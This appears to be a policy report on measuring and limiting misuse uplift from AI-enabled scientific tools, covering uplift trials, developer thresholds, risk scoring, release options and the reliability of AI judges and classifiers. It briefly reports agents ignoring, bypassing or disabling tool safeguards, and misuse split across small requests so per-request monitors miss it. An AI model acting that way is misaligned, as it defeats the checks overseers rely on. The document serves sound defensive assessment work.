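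Some of the limits on AI's usefulness came from the users. Two in five people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, errors that novices couldn't easily spot. An agent that runs a simulator and checks the output itself avoids part of this problem, since the user doesn't have to know what to ask next. The models are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

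A laboratory test also has limits. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, set anything up or avoid attention. They did the tasks separately rather than as parts of a single project. They also had only eight weeks, and a determined group might spend much longer.

A developer also can't run a laboratory trial for every release. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, notes that researchers have to observe participants directly, both for safety and to collect data, and that designing the protocols is slow and expensive. AI systems change so fast that the results may be out of date before the study is finished.

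Tests on a computer are much cheaper than laboratory trials and, for a modelling tool, closer to the real task. Gupta and colleagues cite one from 2026 in which 57 novices answered biology questions about four times as accurately with AI as without it, using models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The outcomes aren't directly comparable, but the difference between this result and the laboratory trial's factor of 1.4 fits the idea that AI helps more with thinking than with handling equipment. Parameter recovery happens entirely on a computer, so an assessor should expect the larger kind of effect at that step, but shouldn't assume that it carries over to the steps where someone has to make something.

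### What developers' thresholds say

After measuring an effect, the assessor has to decide how large it can be before the risk is unacceptable. The large AI developers have published policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these are the nearest thing to a precedent.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for helping novices and a "Critical" threshold for helping experts with new kinds of threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly separates known weapons from novel ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to people with low to medium resources, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to specific threat scenarios. Gupta and colleagues based the criteria they tested on Amazon's wording.

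| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and use them | Not stated |
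| Anthropic, novel weapons | Ability to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google | Uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta | Ability to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI |
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets non-experts reliably produce and use a weapon | Other public tools |

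(Meta's baseline comes from the comparison of policies by Gupta and colleagues.)

The baselines differ enough to change whether a tool counts as providing uplift. A tool that helps a user exactly as much as the best chatbot of 2023 did would provide no uplift by the standard Anthropic applies to novel weapons, but it could provide substantial uplift by OpenAI's or Google's.

The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to better fit the threat it was worried about (Anthropic, 2026). In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A reviewer who borrows a threshold should record which version of the framework it came from.

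None of the wording is precise enough to apply directly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Some of the policies have since changed, but the words "significantly" and "substantially" remain. Gupta and colleagues improve on this by replacing such words with numbers, though their choice of ten percentage points is somewhat arbitrary.

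Existing thresholds also give little guidance for physics tools. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological threats only as a subject for research, arguing that much of the necessary information is classified and that nobody can fully study the risk without it. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. Google and Amazon include nuclear threats, but in general terms that don't mention simulators or parameters. The developer of a physics tool will therefore have to write its own threshold. In the battery example, the threshold might be that the share of engineering graduates who recover the three parameters is at least 20 percentage points higher with the agent than with the 2021 version of PyBaMM and a search engine.

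### The moving baseline

The year 2021 matters in that example. Suppose 10% of people could recover a sensitive parameter before AI tools existed, each new tool raises that figure by eight percentage points, and developers consider a ten-point rise material.

| Release | People who succeed | Rise over the previous tool | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second | 26% | 8 points | 16 points |
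| Third | 34% | 8 points | 24 points |
| Fourth | 42% | 8 points | 32 points |
| Fifth | 50% | 8 points | 40 points |

Each release of a tool can look harmless when compared only with the one before it, even if the total gain is large. For example, if each release raises the share of users who can complete a task by 8 percentage points, five releases raise it from 10% to 50%. Trials comparing successive releases would probably miss these increases. Detecting the rise from 26% to 34% takes about 510 people per group, so a trial with 80 per group would usually find no significant difference, and the same is true of the other four increases.

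The problem can arise even when tools are not released one after another. If two companies release equally capable tools on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own tool adds nothing to what the other provides.

There is still a serious case for comparing a tool with the current alternatives. A developer deciding whether to release a tool wants to know how much risk the release would add, which is called its "marginal risk". If anyone can already download an equally good tool, withholding this one inconveniences legitimate users and prevents very little harm. Google's risk threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, but when the company decides whether to accept a risk, it also considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. Anthropic has also moved in this direction. In its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models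 acceptable in absolute terms, whatever its competitors did. In its current policy, it argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace.

Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. The company may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company publicly says it is doing so, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. If two companies both followed this rule, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could become less protective than the other. But if one company ignored the rule, the others could still weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly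 more protective than that company's.

An assessor who uses current tools as the baseline should check that the user of concern can actually access them. A model restricted to approved customers belongs in the baseline only for those customers. A hosted model may also gain new safeguards or become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 was for a time in June. Downloaded weights are much more likely to remain available.

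A baseline without AI doesn't change as AI improves, but it is hard to define for physics software. Excluding every learned model would rule out Bayesian optimisation, a standard tool that relies on a learned surrogate. Excluding only generative AI would rule out the diffusion model that generates laser pulses but arguably not the older network that does the same job, though they are two versions of the same system. The control group will also include people who have learned from chatbots for years, and they will keep that knowledge during the test.

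Setting the baseline at a fixed date avoids most arguments about definitions, but the comparison gets less relevant every year. By 2030, almost any competent tool will beat what people had in 2021, even if it adds nothing to the other tools on the market. It is also hard to recreate the internet as it was on a past date. Physics software and textbooks are easier, since old versions of simulators and optimisers are often still available and printed books don't change.

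It is probably best to set the threshold against the tools available on a fixed date, and to decide whether to release a particular tool by comparing it with current ones. The first comparison shows how dangerous the capability has become, and the second shows how much difference one developer can still make by withholding a tool. A tool that adds a lot of uplift over the fixed-date baseline but little over current tools is one of several that together have made something dangerous easier, and restricting only one of them won't help much.

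A trial that makes both comparisons needs three groups instead of two, or about 240 people in the battery example. A developer who can't afford that could test the AI alone against both baselines and run the human trial only when the two results would lead to different decisions. Storing the fixed baseline's old software, documents and task together also helps, because the next developer can then test their tool against the same baseline.

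## Scoring a tool and deciding how to release it

A trial measures how much a tool helps with one task, but people will use a released tool for tasks its developers never thought of. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), workshop participants compared the problem to 3D printers, which can make guns although their designers had other uses in mind.

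Nobody can run a trial for every possible use of a tool. Developers can instead use a scoring scheme, which takes fewer resources and rates the tool on features that should matter for many tasks. The ratings help them decide how to release the tool. Biology has the most developed schemes, and much of their approach also applies to physics.

### How biologists score tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index in 2025. They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, found more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a composite score that combines each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*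 lists 13 tools as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) also reports that the Index showed no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how easy the tool was to get. Developers apparently weren't restricting the riskier tools more than the others, although with only 57 tools a weak correlation would be easy to miss.

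Including availability in the score makes sense for a government surveying tools already in use, but it can mislead a developer deciding how to release a new tool, because that decision changes availability. Suppose a composite score multiplies capability by availability, each rated from 1 to 5. A tool with a capability of 4 that nobody outside the laboratory can use has an availability of 1 and a composite of 4, which looks low enough to justify publishing it. Publishing it would raise availability to 5 and the composite to 20. The developer should score capability by itself and then calculate a separate composite for each way of releasing the tool.

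Publishing scores can also be hazardous. The Index doesn't name the tools it assessed, which Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, think is a deliberate precaution. The Index's successor, the Risk Index Observatory, will publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments. RAND plans to update the Observatory continuously and add a calculator that developers can use to estimate risk from a model's characteristics and their release plans. RAND doesn't intend the estimate as a safety certificate.

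RAND also published a scoring tool in February 2026. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), the tool covers AI-assisted changes to five viral functions, such as which hosts a virus can infect. It scores how severe a change could be and how much technical capability someone would need to make it. RAND suggests using the scores as a basis for regulatory red lines and conditions on federal funding.

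These axes roughly match the harm ceiling and the skill floor, which a single composite score would blend. Separate axes also make rescoring quicker, because a better general-purpose model will often change only the capability score.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that assessors look for dangerous capabilities instead of dangerous organisms. Biosecurity rules have long relied on lists of pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow, but they miss anything new and can make people less watchful. The paper gives an example of an AI capability for each category of laboratory research that US policy had already singled out for risk assessment. Only one of these capabilities, designing viral variants that escape immunity, had been fully achieved and validated when the paper was written.

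Under one proposal, evaluators would test first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a disease that spreads can harm far more people than it first infects. They would also set a threshold and a response for each capability in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

A similar list for physics might include predicting performance well enough to skip a physical test, or working out a device's design from measurements taken outside it. These capabilities would need a different ranking method because devices don't reproduce. The harm one success could cause and the scarcity of the materials are probably better criteria.

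### How sure the assessor can be

A score can rest on a guess or on years of data, and it looks the same either way. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to tell the difference. They take a system X and a malicious use Y, and separate three stages of evidence:

1. *Plausibility.* Can X do Y at all, even once? Testers try to make it happen.
2. *Performance.* How well does X do Y? Benchmarks and experiments measure quality, reliability, cost, and the improvement over other methods.
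3. *Observed use.* Do people actually use X for Y? The evidence comes from monitoring, journalism and databases of incidents.

If the agent correctly recovered the electrode porosity once, that would show it could plausibly help the firm copy a rival's battery. The trial in the previous section would measure performance, and copied cells made with the agent's help would count as observed use.

A failed plausibility test is weak evidence that misuse is implausible, because a better prompt, another tool or a second try might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that a near miss still counts as plausible if later improvements could turn it into a success. Testers can also train the system on the harmful task, or on a safe stand-in for it. If it fails even then, it is unlikely to succeed as released.

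Evidence from observed use usually comes too late to help with a tool anyone can download. People also hide misuse, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that none has occurred.

The framework depends on someone thinking of the right Ys, which is the hardest part of assessing a whole tool. Goldstein and Sastry suggest methods such as asking experts in different fields, studying the misuse of earlier systems, and going through published lists of risks. For a physics tool, the assessor can also list all the simulator's inputs and outputs and ask which threat chains include any of them. This won't find every use, but it will often find ones that aren't in the tool's documentation.

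### A score sheet for physics tools

Not every program needs a score. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on tools that predict or design, and excludes those that only display, annotate or analyse existing biology because they don't ease the main difficulties of developing a weapon. For the same reason, assessors in physics could skip a program that only plots temperature readings.

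The sheet below is a draft that nobody has validated. Each entry gets 0, 1 or 2, with 1 for anything in between.

| Entry | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | No known route to serious harm | The simulator covers a step in a serious threat chain | Judgement, based on the threat chain |
| Design objectives | Accepts only measured data | Accepts any goal the user states | Good |
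| Parameter libraries | None, or textbook constants | Expert tuning rules, selected values or records of real tests | Thin |
| Validity range | Unreliable in the conditions a misuser needs | Checked against experiments in those conditions | Good for accuracy, missing for misuse |
| Autonomy | Runs one fit when told to | Plans, runs, repairs errors and chooses the next step | Demonstrations |
| Skill needed | A specialist has to prepare the inputs | A graduate in another field can use it | None yet from physics |

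The evidence is strongest for scoring a tool's design objectives. Changing one number switched the laser pulse system from reproducing pulses to improving them. Chan and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which researchers took a drug-discovery model built to minimise toxicity and set it to maximise toxicity instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. These candidates were far from being weapons, but changing the model's objective took almost no work. The assessor should therefore score every objective a user could enter, including the reverse of the intended one.

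There is little evidence on how much libraries contribute because agents tend to get several kinds of help at once, as the cosmology agent did. A developer could measure this by running the same tool with and without its library.

A tool is less accurate outside its validity range, as the growing ripple example showed, but nobody knows how much those errors would hold back someone trying to misuse it. That depends on whether the person would notice the errors and whether a failed attempt would be expensive or dangerous.

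There are impressive demonstrations of autonomy, such as Livermore's design assistant running a whole design loop by conversation, but no comparison of misuse with and without it. The skill entry has the weakest support, because none of the trials in the previous section gave people a physics simulator. Until someone runs such a trial, the skill score is a guess, and the sheet should label it as one.

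The sheet leaves out model size. Regulators have used training computation as a rough guide to how dangerous a chatbot might be, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes whether this works for specialised biological tools as an open question. It may not work for physics either, since the battery agent did almost as well with a mid-sized language model as with a larger one.

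Adding up the six scores can be very misleading. The cosmology agent might get 0 for subject, 0 for objectives, 2 for libraries, 1 for validity, 2 for autonomy and 1 for skill, a total of 6. A bare simulator of a hazardous process, with a design mode but no agent, might get 2, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Its total is also 6, even though it might hurt people and the cosmology agent can't. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, since both products are zero. The simulator's zeros are for libraries and autonomy, and a user could supply both.

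The assessment works better if the subject is scored first. If that score is 0, the assessment can end there because the other five scores don't matter. Otherwise, the assessor should report the other five separately, each with the PPOu stage that supports it, and ask which of the low scores a user could easily raise.

### Scoring the tool together with its agents

The simulator in that example is no longer bare once somebody connects it to an AI agent, and its developer doesn't control when that happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from an industry body of AI developers, argues that agents and biological tools together can create risks that neither creates to the same degree alone. Agents can choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, fix errors and interpret the output, so a user can get past obstacles that used to require training,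 even if the agent doesn't advance the science.

The brief is explicitly preliminary and draws largely on conversations with experts, so it justifies running tests better than it measures the danger. Lee and colleagues tested agents based on seven leading language models by asking them 61 questions about which biological tool to use and letting them search the web. When a question described only a function, such as designing a protein, many of the models scored around 80%. Every model did worse when the question described a goal within a larger project.

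The agents then had to operate two real tools. One task was to reproduce results from a published paper after the researchers had removed the data tables, and another was to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein. The agents often succeeded, but most weren't consistent. Failures frequently came from mishandling data or from errors in working independently. Adding biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help. These failures look like mistakes that better models will make less often, so a developer shouldn't count on them for protection.

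The models whose weights are not public also frequently refused risky requests. These refusals offer some protection, but they come from the agent, and a user can switch to a model that doesn't refuse. Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may also ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside the tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

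According to the brief, agents could also approximate a restricted tool from papers, documentation, benchmark data and open-source software, or restore abilities that the developer had removed. Besides running the tool with a capable agent, an assessor should therefore give the same agent only the published paper and see how much of the tool it can recreate. If the agent produces an equally good tool in a week, withholding the original delays access by a week.

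Physics tools probably differ a lot in how easy they are to rebuild. An agent could write another loop around PyBaMM in an afternoon, because the simulator is public. The laser pulse system was trained on a million runs of LILAC, and an agent without access to LILAC or a comparable simulator would have no data to train a copy on.

### Four ways to release a tool

*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a continuum between open-source and closed tools. For most physics tools, developers can choose among four options that cover this range.

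| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The subject score is 0, or the tool adds little to what is public | Nobody can undo it |
| Publish the method without sensitive data or objectives | Most of the risk comes from a part that outsiders can't easily replace | Users may supply the missing part |
| Restrict access to verified users | The working tool is risky, but the operator can check who uses it and how | It takes staff and money, and agents may rebuild the tool |
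| Withhold | Even one answer could contribute to serious harm, or the operator can't monitor use | Science loses the tool |

The developer should score each release option as if it were a separate tool. If removing a library lowers the score enough, the developer can make the rest public.

Leaving something out of a tool works better when it is hard to replace. The makers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect people from its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity. The missing data were obtainable, so leaving them out only delayed the model's gaining this ability. Leaving out records of physical tests that only one laboratory holds would work much better, because an outsider would have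 to repeat the tests.

Withholding objectives usually protects very little, because a user can write one in a sentence and have an agent like Livermore's try variations.

Some developers already use verified access. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biological research abilities of its most capable model from general users. The article also describes a proposal to give only legitimate scientists access to the data most relevant to misuse, which could leave the software itself open.

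A verified-access physics service can accept only files of measured data, limit the number of queries and keep logs. The Frontier Model Forum advises monitoring what an agent does across tool calls, code and data as well as what the user types. This matters in physics because the simulator's input file may show signs of misuse that a prompt such as "improve the fit" does not.

Withholding a tool makes little sense if the accompanying paper contains everything an agent needs to recreate it. A developer who withholds a tool also has to withhold its documentation, benchmark data and validation tables. That may mean publishing almost nothing, so withholding should be rare.

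### What restriction costs

Open publication lets other scientists build on results and check them. Errors are easier to find this way, as the published list of capsules from Livermore's assistant showed. Participants at the National Academies workshop pointed out that open publication also speeds up countermeasures, so restricting a tool can hinder people working on defences.

Withholding a tool causes small losses for many people, and an assessor who thinks only about the worst user will overlook them. Suppose a tool would save 500 laboratories two weeks each per year. Withholding it would lose about 20 years of researchers' time every year. A verified-access scheme that admits 80% of the laboratories would reduce the loss to about four years, plus the time spent on paperwork. The rejected laboratories would probably include a disproportionate number from small institutions and poorer countries,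 which find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate.

Restriction can also have a legal cost, because it can bring results back under export control.

Restriction may still be right for a tool that could contribute to mass casualties, but the developer should estimate how much research it would prevent and compare that loss with the expected harm from the threat chain. Many workshop participants favoured a tiered approach that restricts only high-risk work. By that standard, most parameter-recovery tools should be public, because most of them recover low-risk quantities such as porosity.

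### When to reopen the decision

A score describes a tool at one moment, but the tool's circumstances keep changing. The assessor should write down in advance which events will require reconsidering the release decision.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A stronger language model or agent comes out | Autonomy, skill needed, and whether an agent can rebuild the tool |
| Someone publishes a relevant dataset or test record | Parameter libraries and validity range |
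| The developer adds a simulator, a permission or a kind of objective | The whole sheet, starting with the subject |
| An equally good tool becomes public | Whether restriction still prevents anything |
| A trial or a report of misuse appears | Any score that was a guess |

The first two can raise the risk of a tool that hasn't changed. A simulator that once needed a specialist may become usable by anyone with a chatbot, and a new dataset may supply the part that the developer left out. Someone has to be responsible for noticing these changes, which is easily forgotten when a research project ends and the researchers move on.

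Workshop participants suggested that developers make "if-then" commitments. For example, a developer might promise that if an openly downloadable model can run its simulator without help in eight out of ten attempts, the developer will repeat the assessment within a month and accept no new users until the reassessment is finished. A number and a deadline make such a promise much harder to ignore than a general intention to keep the tool under review. Pannu and colleagues expect developers to revise their thresholds regularly as evaluation results come in.

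These commitments work only while the developer controls the tool. A developer can open a restricted tool later but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Before publishing a tool whose subject score is above 0, the assessor should therefore score it with the agents likely to exist in a year or two, using a safety margin like the one Goldstein and Sastry recommend. If the result is unclear, the developer can first host the tool for verified users and learn from the usage logs what they try to do with it, which no test before release can show.

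## How reliable the judges are

Most entries on a score sheet are judgements, usually made first by the tool's developer. AI reviewers or outside experts may then check them. These judges tend to make different mistakes, so it helps to know who made a judgement before deciding how far to trust it.

### Authors on their own tools

Many machine-learning papers now include a statement about possible harm. Four papers on physics and engineering tools show how much these statements vary.

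The most dismissive judgment comes from *3DID* (Hao, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which presents a tool that designs three-dimensional shapes from scratch. In tests on cars, its designs had about 14% less simulated drag than those of the best competing method. In the paper's checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the authors answer "NA" (not applicable) on safeguards, saying the tool has "minimal risk of misuse". They also say the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, but the appendix they cite lists only benefits.

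Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PIS*, recover hidden properties, such as the stiffness of the material inside a structure, from as few as 12 measurement points. They don't foresee the tool contributing to surveillance, discrimination or other ethical harms, but they warn about accidents, because an overconfident result could lead an engineer to miss structural damage. They suggest that users check the tool's uncertainty estimates. In their tests, the correlation between those estimates and the actual errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.85, so in some cases this check would be fairly weak protection.

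In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present an engineering agent that operates the modelling software MATLAB, watches simulations as they run and intervenes when something goes wrong. They acknowledge that malicious people could use such an agent to design components for harmful systems, such as autonomous weapons. They call for guardrails that would detect and refuse these requests, but say these still need to be developed. The code is already public, so a user could remove any guardrails.

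Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, who made the laser pulse system, write that tools like theirs could be misapplied to speed up the design of "high-energy systems beyond the intended scientific context", but they don't say which systems. They also point out that a badly designed pulse weakens the implosion instead of causing a runaway reaction, and that a laser facility would review any new pulse before firing it. Both points are reasons to worry less about accidents, but neither applies to someone who deliberately uses the method with a different simulator.

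None of the four statements really addresses uplift, because none compares the tool with what a misuser could already get elsewhere. The NeurIPS checklist has no question about this comparison. Its question on safeguards covers releases with "a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Authors decide for themselves whether their work belongs in that group.

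The checklist's question on broader impacts is better because it covers harm from correct use, wrong results and misuse. But its examples are mostly disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and loss of privacy, and none are physical hazards. Authors also need to report a harm only if there is a "direct path" to it. A paper on a generic method for training neural networks, for instance, needn't mention that the method could help people make deepfakes faster. This sensibly avoids pages of boilerplate, but it also exempts most general physics tools, because their worst uses usually require someone to connect a different simulator.

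Authors tend to claim benefits from everything their method might do but consider only the risks of what they tested. The answer "NA" is probably right for a tool that designs cars, but the same paper lists aerospace engineering among the fields that could benefit. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues similarly describe their framework as free of fusion-specific assumptions and suitable for chemical process design, yet answer "N/A" on safeguards. Zhang and colleagues count it as a benefit that users no longer need to master the details of sophisticated software, which means the agent lowers the level of skill required.

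A reviewer can catch this error by asking whether each claimed benefit has a harmful counterpart. It helps if a second person from another field does the same before reading the authors' statement. The authors should also give a reason that someone can check, such as "the tool accepts only car bodies, and equally good software is free," rather than just "minimal risk."

These four papers show that a missing warning is weak evidence of safety. The paper with the most explicit warning isn't necessarily the most dangerous, because its authors may have thought harder about the question. The papers don't show how often authors are wrong, since nobody has established the right answers.

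### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer has no stake in the papers it judges and can read thousands of them, but two AI reviewers can give the same paper quite different scores.

In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three language models each write one proposal for misusing each of 51 published papers on language technology. Each model then rated all 153 proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness, and the researchers averaged the three scores for each rating. Higher scores mean a more worrying proposal.

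| Reviewer | Proposals by GPT-4.1 | Proposals by Grok-3 | Proposals by Gemini-2.5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

A gap of about three quarters of a point can change which proposals get human review. Suppose a conference sends every proposal that scores 4 or more to a human. With GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, it would send all the proposals written by GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, and most of Gemini's. With Gemini-2.5-pro as the reviewer, it would send at most half of each set.

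The models agreed closely on harmfulness but agreed less on feasibility and soundness. This is unfortunate, because feasibility covers what an assessor most needs to know, including how much skill, time and money the misuse would take. Almost anyone can see that a plan to deceive the public would be harmful if it worked, but it is harder to judge whether it would work.

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet serve as reliable judges of misuse. The study gives good evidence that the models disagree, but without human ratings it can't show which was closest to the truth. The averages also don't show whether the models ranked the proposals in the same order. If they did, one could correct for a lenient judge by moving its threshold. GPT-4.1 made one clear mistake when it marked a dataset's name as present in a proposal that had left it out, a gap the other two models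 noticed.

The paper also suggests that the models score their own proposals higher than those of other models. The table gives only weak support for this, since GPT-4.1 scored Gemini's proposals above its own. All three models are now old. Newer ones may agree more, but an assessor shouldn't assume so without testing them.

*SciHazard* (2026), a set of tests covering 12 disciplines, argues that AI judges make such mistakes because they lack expertise in technical fields and fall back on superficial cues in the wording. Its scoring method looks up relevant information before judging, which the paper says brought its scores closer to those of experts than other methods did. In physics, a judge that relies on wording might flag a student who repeats Taylor's calculation of the Trinity explosion's energy, which has been public for decades, but pass a request to "improve the fit" on a simulator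 that could aid misuse.

To test whether a judge is responding to wording, an assessor can describe one harmless tool twice, once in alarming language and once in bland language, while keeping the physics the same. If the scores differ much, the judge is responding to the words. Giving the judge the simulator's list of inputs and outputs, along with reference material on the field, should reduce this effect.

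### Recognising a risk and acting on it

The best recent evidence on whether models recognise dual-use questions comes from chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with advice from US government experts. It contains 600 questions on practical chemistry, such as designing molecules and purifying products. Chemists wrote each question so that it could plausibly come from a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful plans.

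Scale AI tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help, so the models were accurate enough to be useful.

The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway, and recognising the risk had little to do with whether they refused. When Scale AI gave them examples labelled by experts and asked them to score the severity of new ones, their scores matched the experts' only weakly.

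The weak match on severity is the more important result for an assessor. A judge that can't tell a slightly sensitive question from a very dangerous one is of little use for scoring tools, even if it reliably notices that both are sensitive. Answering a question after recognising its risk isn't always a mistake, because all 600 questions in the benchmark also had a legitimate use.

Anyone testing an AI judge should therefore score recognition, severity and the final decision separately. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) audits 22 models on 300 compounds in a similar way. One task is to identify a compound, and another is to respond to a request for help making or obtaining it. The audit compares the responses to see whether the models that mention a compound's legal status are also the ones that withhold help. A physics version could use harmless parameters and ask the judge first what a quantity is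 for, then how much harm someone could do with it, and finally whether to release it.

### When harmful requests are rare

Some AI judges assess individual conversations instead of whole tools. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, have developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. The operator of a hosted physics tool might want a similar classifier.

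Accuracy alone means little for such a classifier. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a program that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. More useful figures are *sensitivity*, the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and *specificity*, the share of harmless requests that it does not flag.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones, and a service gets a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. (These numbers are for illustration and don't describe the nuclear classifier.) The hypothetical classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms, so only about one flag in 500 is correct.

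| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful requests | Right flags per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 100% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 49,995 | 1 in 501 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 95% | 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 1 in 6 |

Better specificity improves the result far more than perfect sensitivity, which hardly changes it. The last row shows that a much larger share of the same classifier's flags are correct where harmful requests are more common. A developer who tests it on a set that is half harmful will find that 95% of its flags are correct, but that share may be much lower after release.

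If a classifier makes no errors on n test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could therefore still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the example above, that rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 106 would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

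The problem appears in the service's records as a long list of false alarms. Reviewing 50,000 flags at five minutes each would take one person more than two years of working time, and someone who has dismissed 500 in a row may well dismiss the real case of misuse too.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Passing the 50,090 flags to another judge with the same sensitivity and specificity leaves about 90 correct flags and 2,500 false alarms, or one correct flag in 29. Running the same model twice wouldn't reduce false alarms this much, because it would probably repeat most of its mistakes. A single flag should have mild consequences, such as a question about the user's purpose, because closing accounts after one flag would punish hundreds of innocent people for every guilty one.

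The same arithmetic applies to judgements about tools. If one physics tool in 100 adds a serious risk, a reviewer who correctly classifies 95% of the risky tools and 95% of the others will be wrong about roughly five in six of the tools they flag as risky. A flag from such a reviewer is therefore a poor reason to withhold a tool, though it does justify a closer look.

### Requests that add up

A judge can also assess each request correctly but miss a user's misuse when it is spread across several requests. Suppose someone asks a battery service for an electrode's thickness on Monday, its porosity on Tuesday and its particle size on Wednesday. Each request is ordinary, but together they cover much of a rival's design.

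Suppose one user in 10,000 is copying a battery, and such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to make each of these requests. One request raises the chance that a user is copying a battery to about one in 5,000, which is too low for a sensible judge to act on. Ten such requests multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising the chance to about one in 11.

But this calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and they rarely are. An honest battery engineer also needs the thickness, the porosity and the particle size. If nearly everyone who asks for the first also asks for the rest, the later requests add almost no information. A judge that simply added up suspicious requests would mostly flag diligent engineers.

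Agents make judging harder because they break a task into many small calls to a simulator. A judge that examines one call at a time may never see the task's purpose, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

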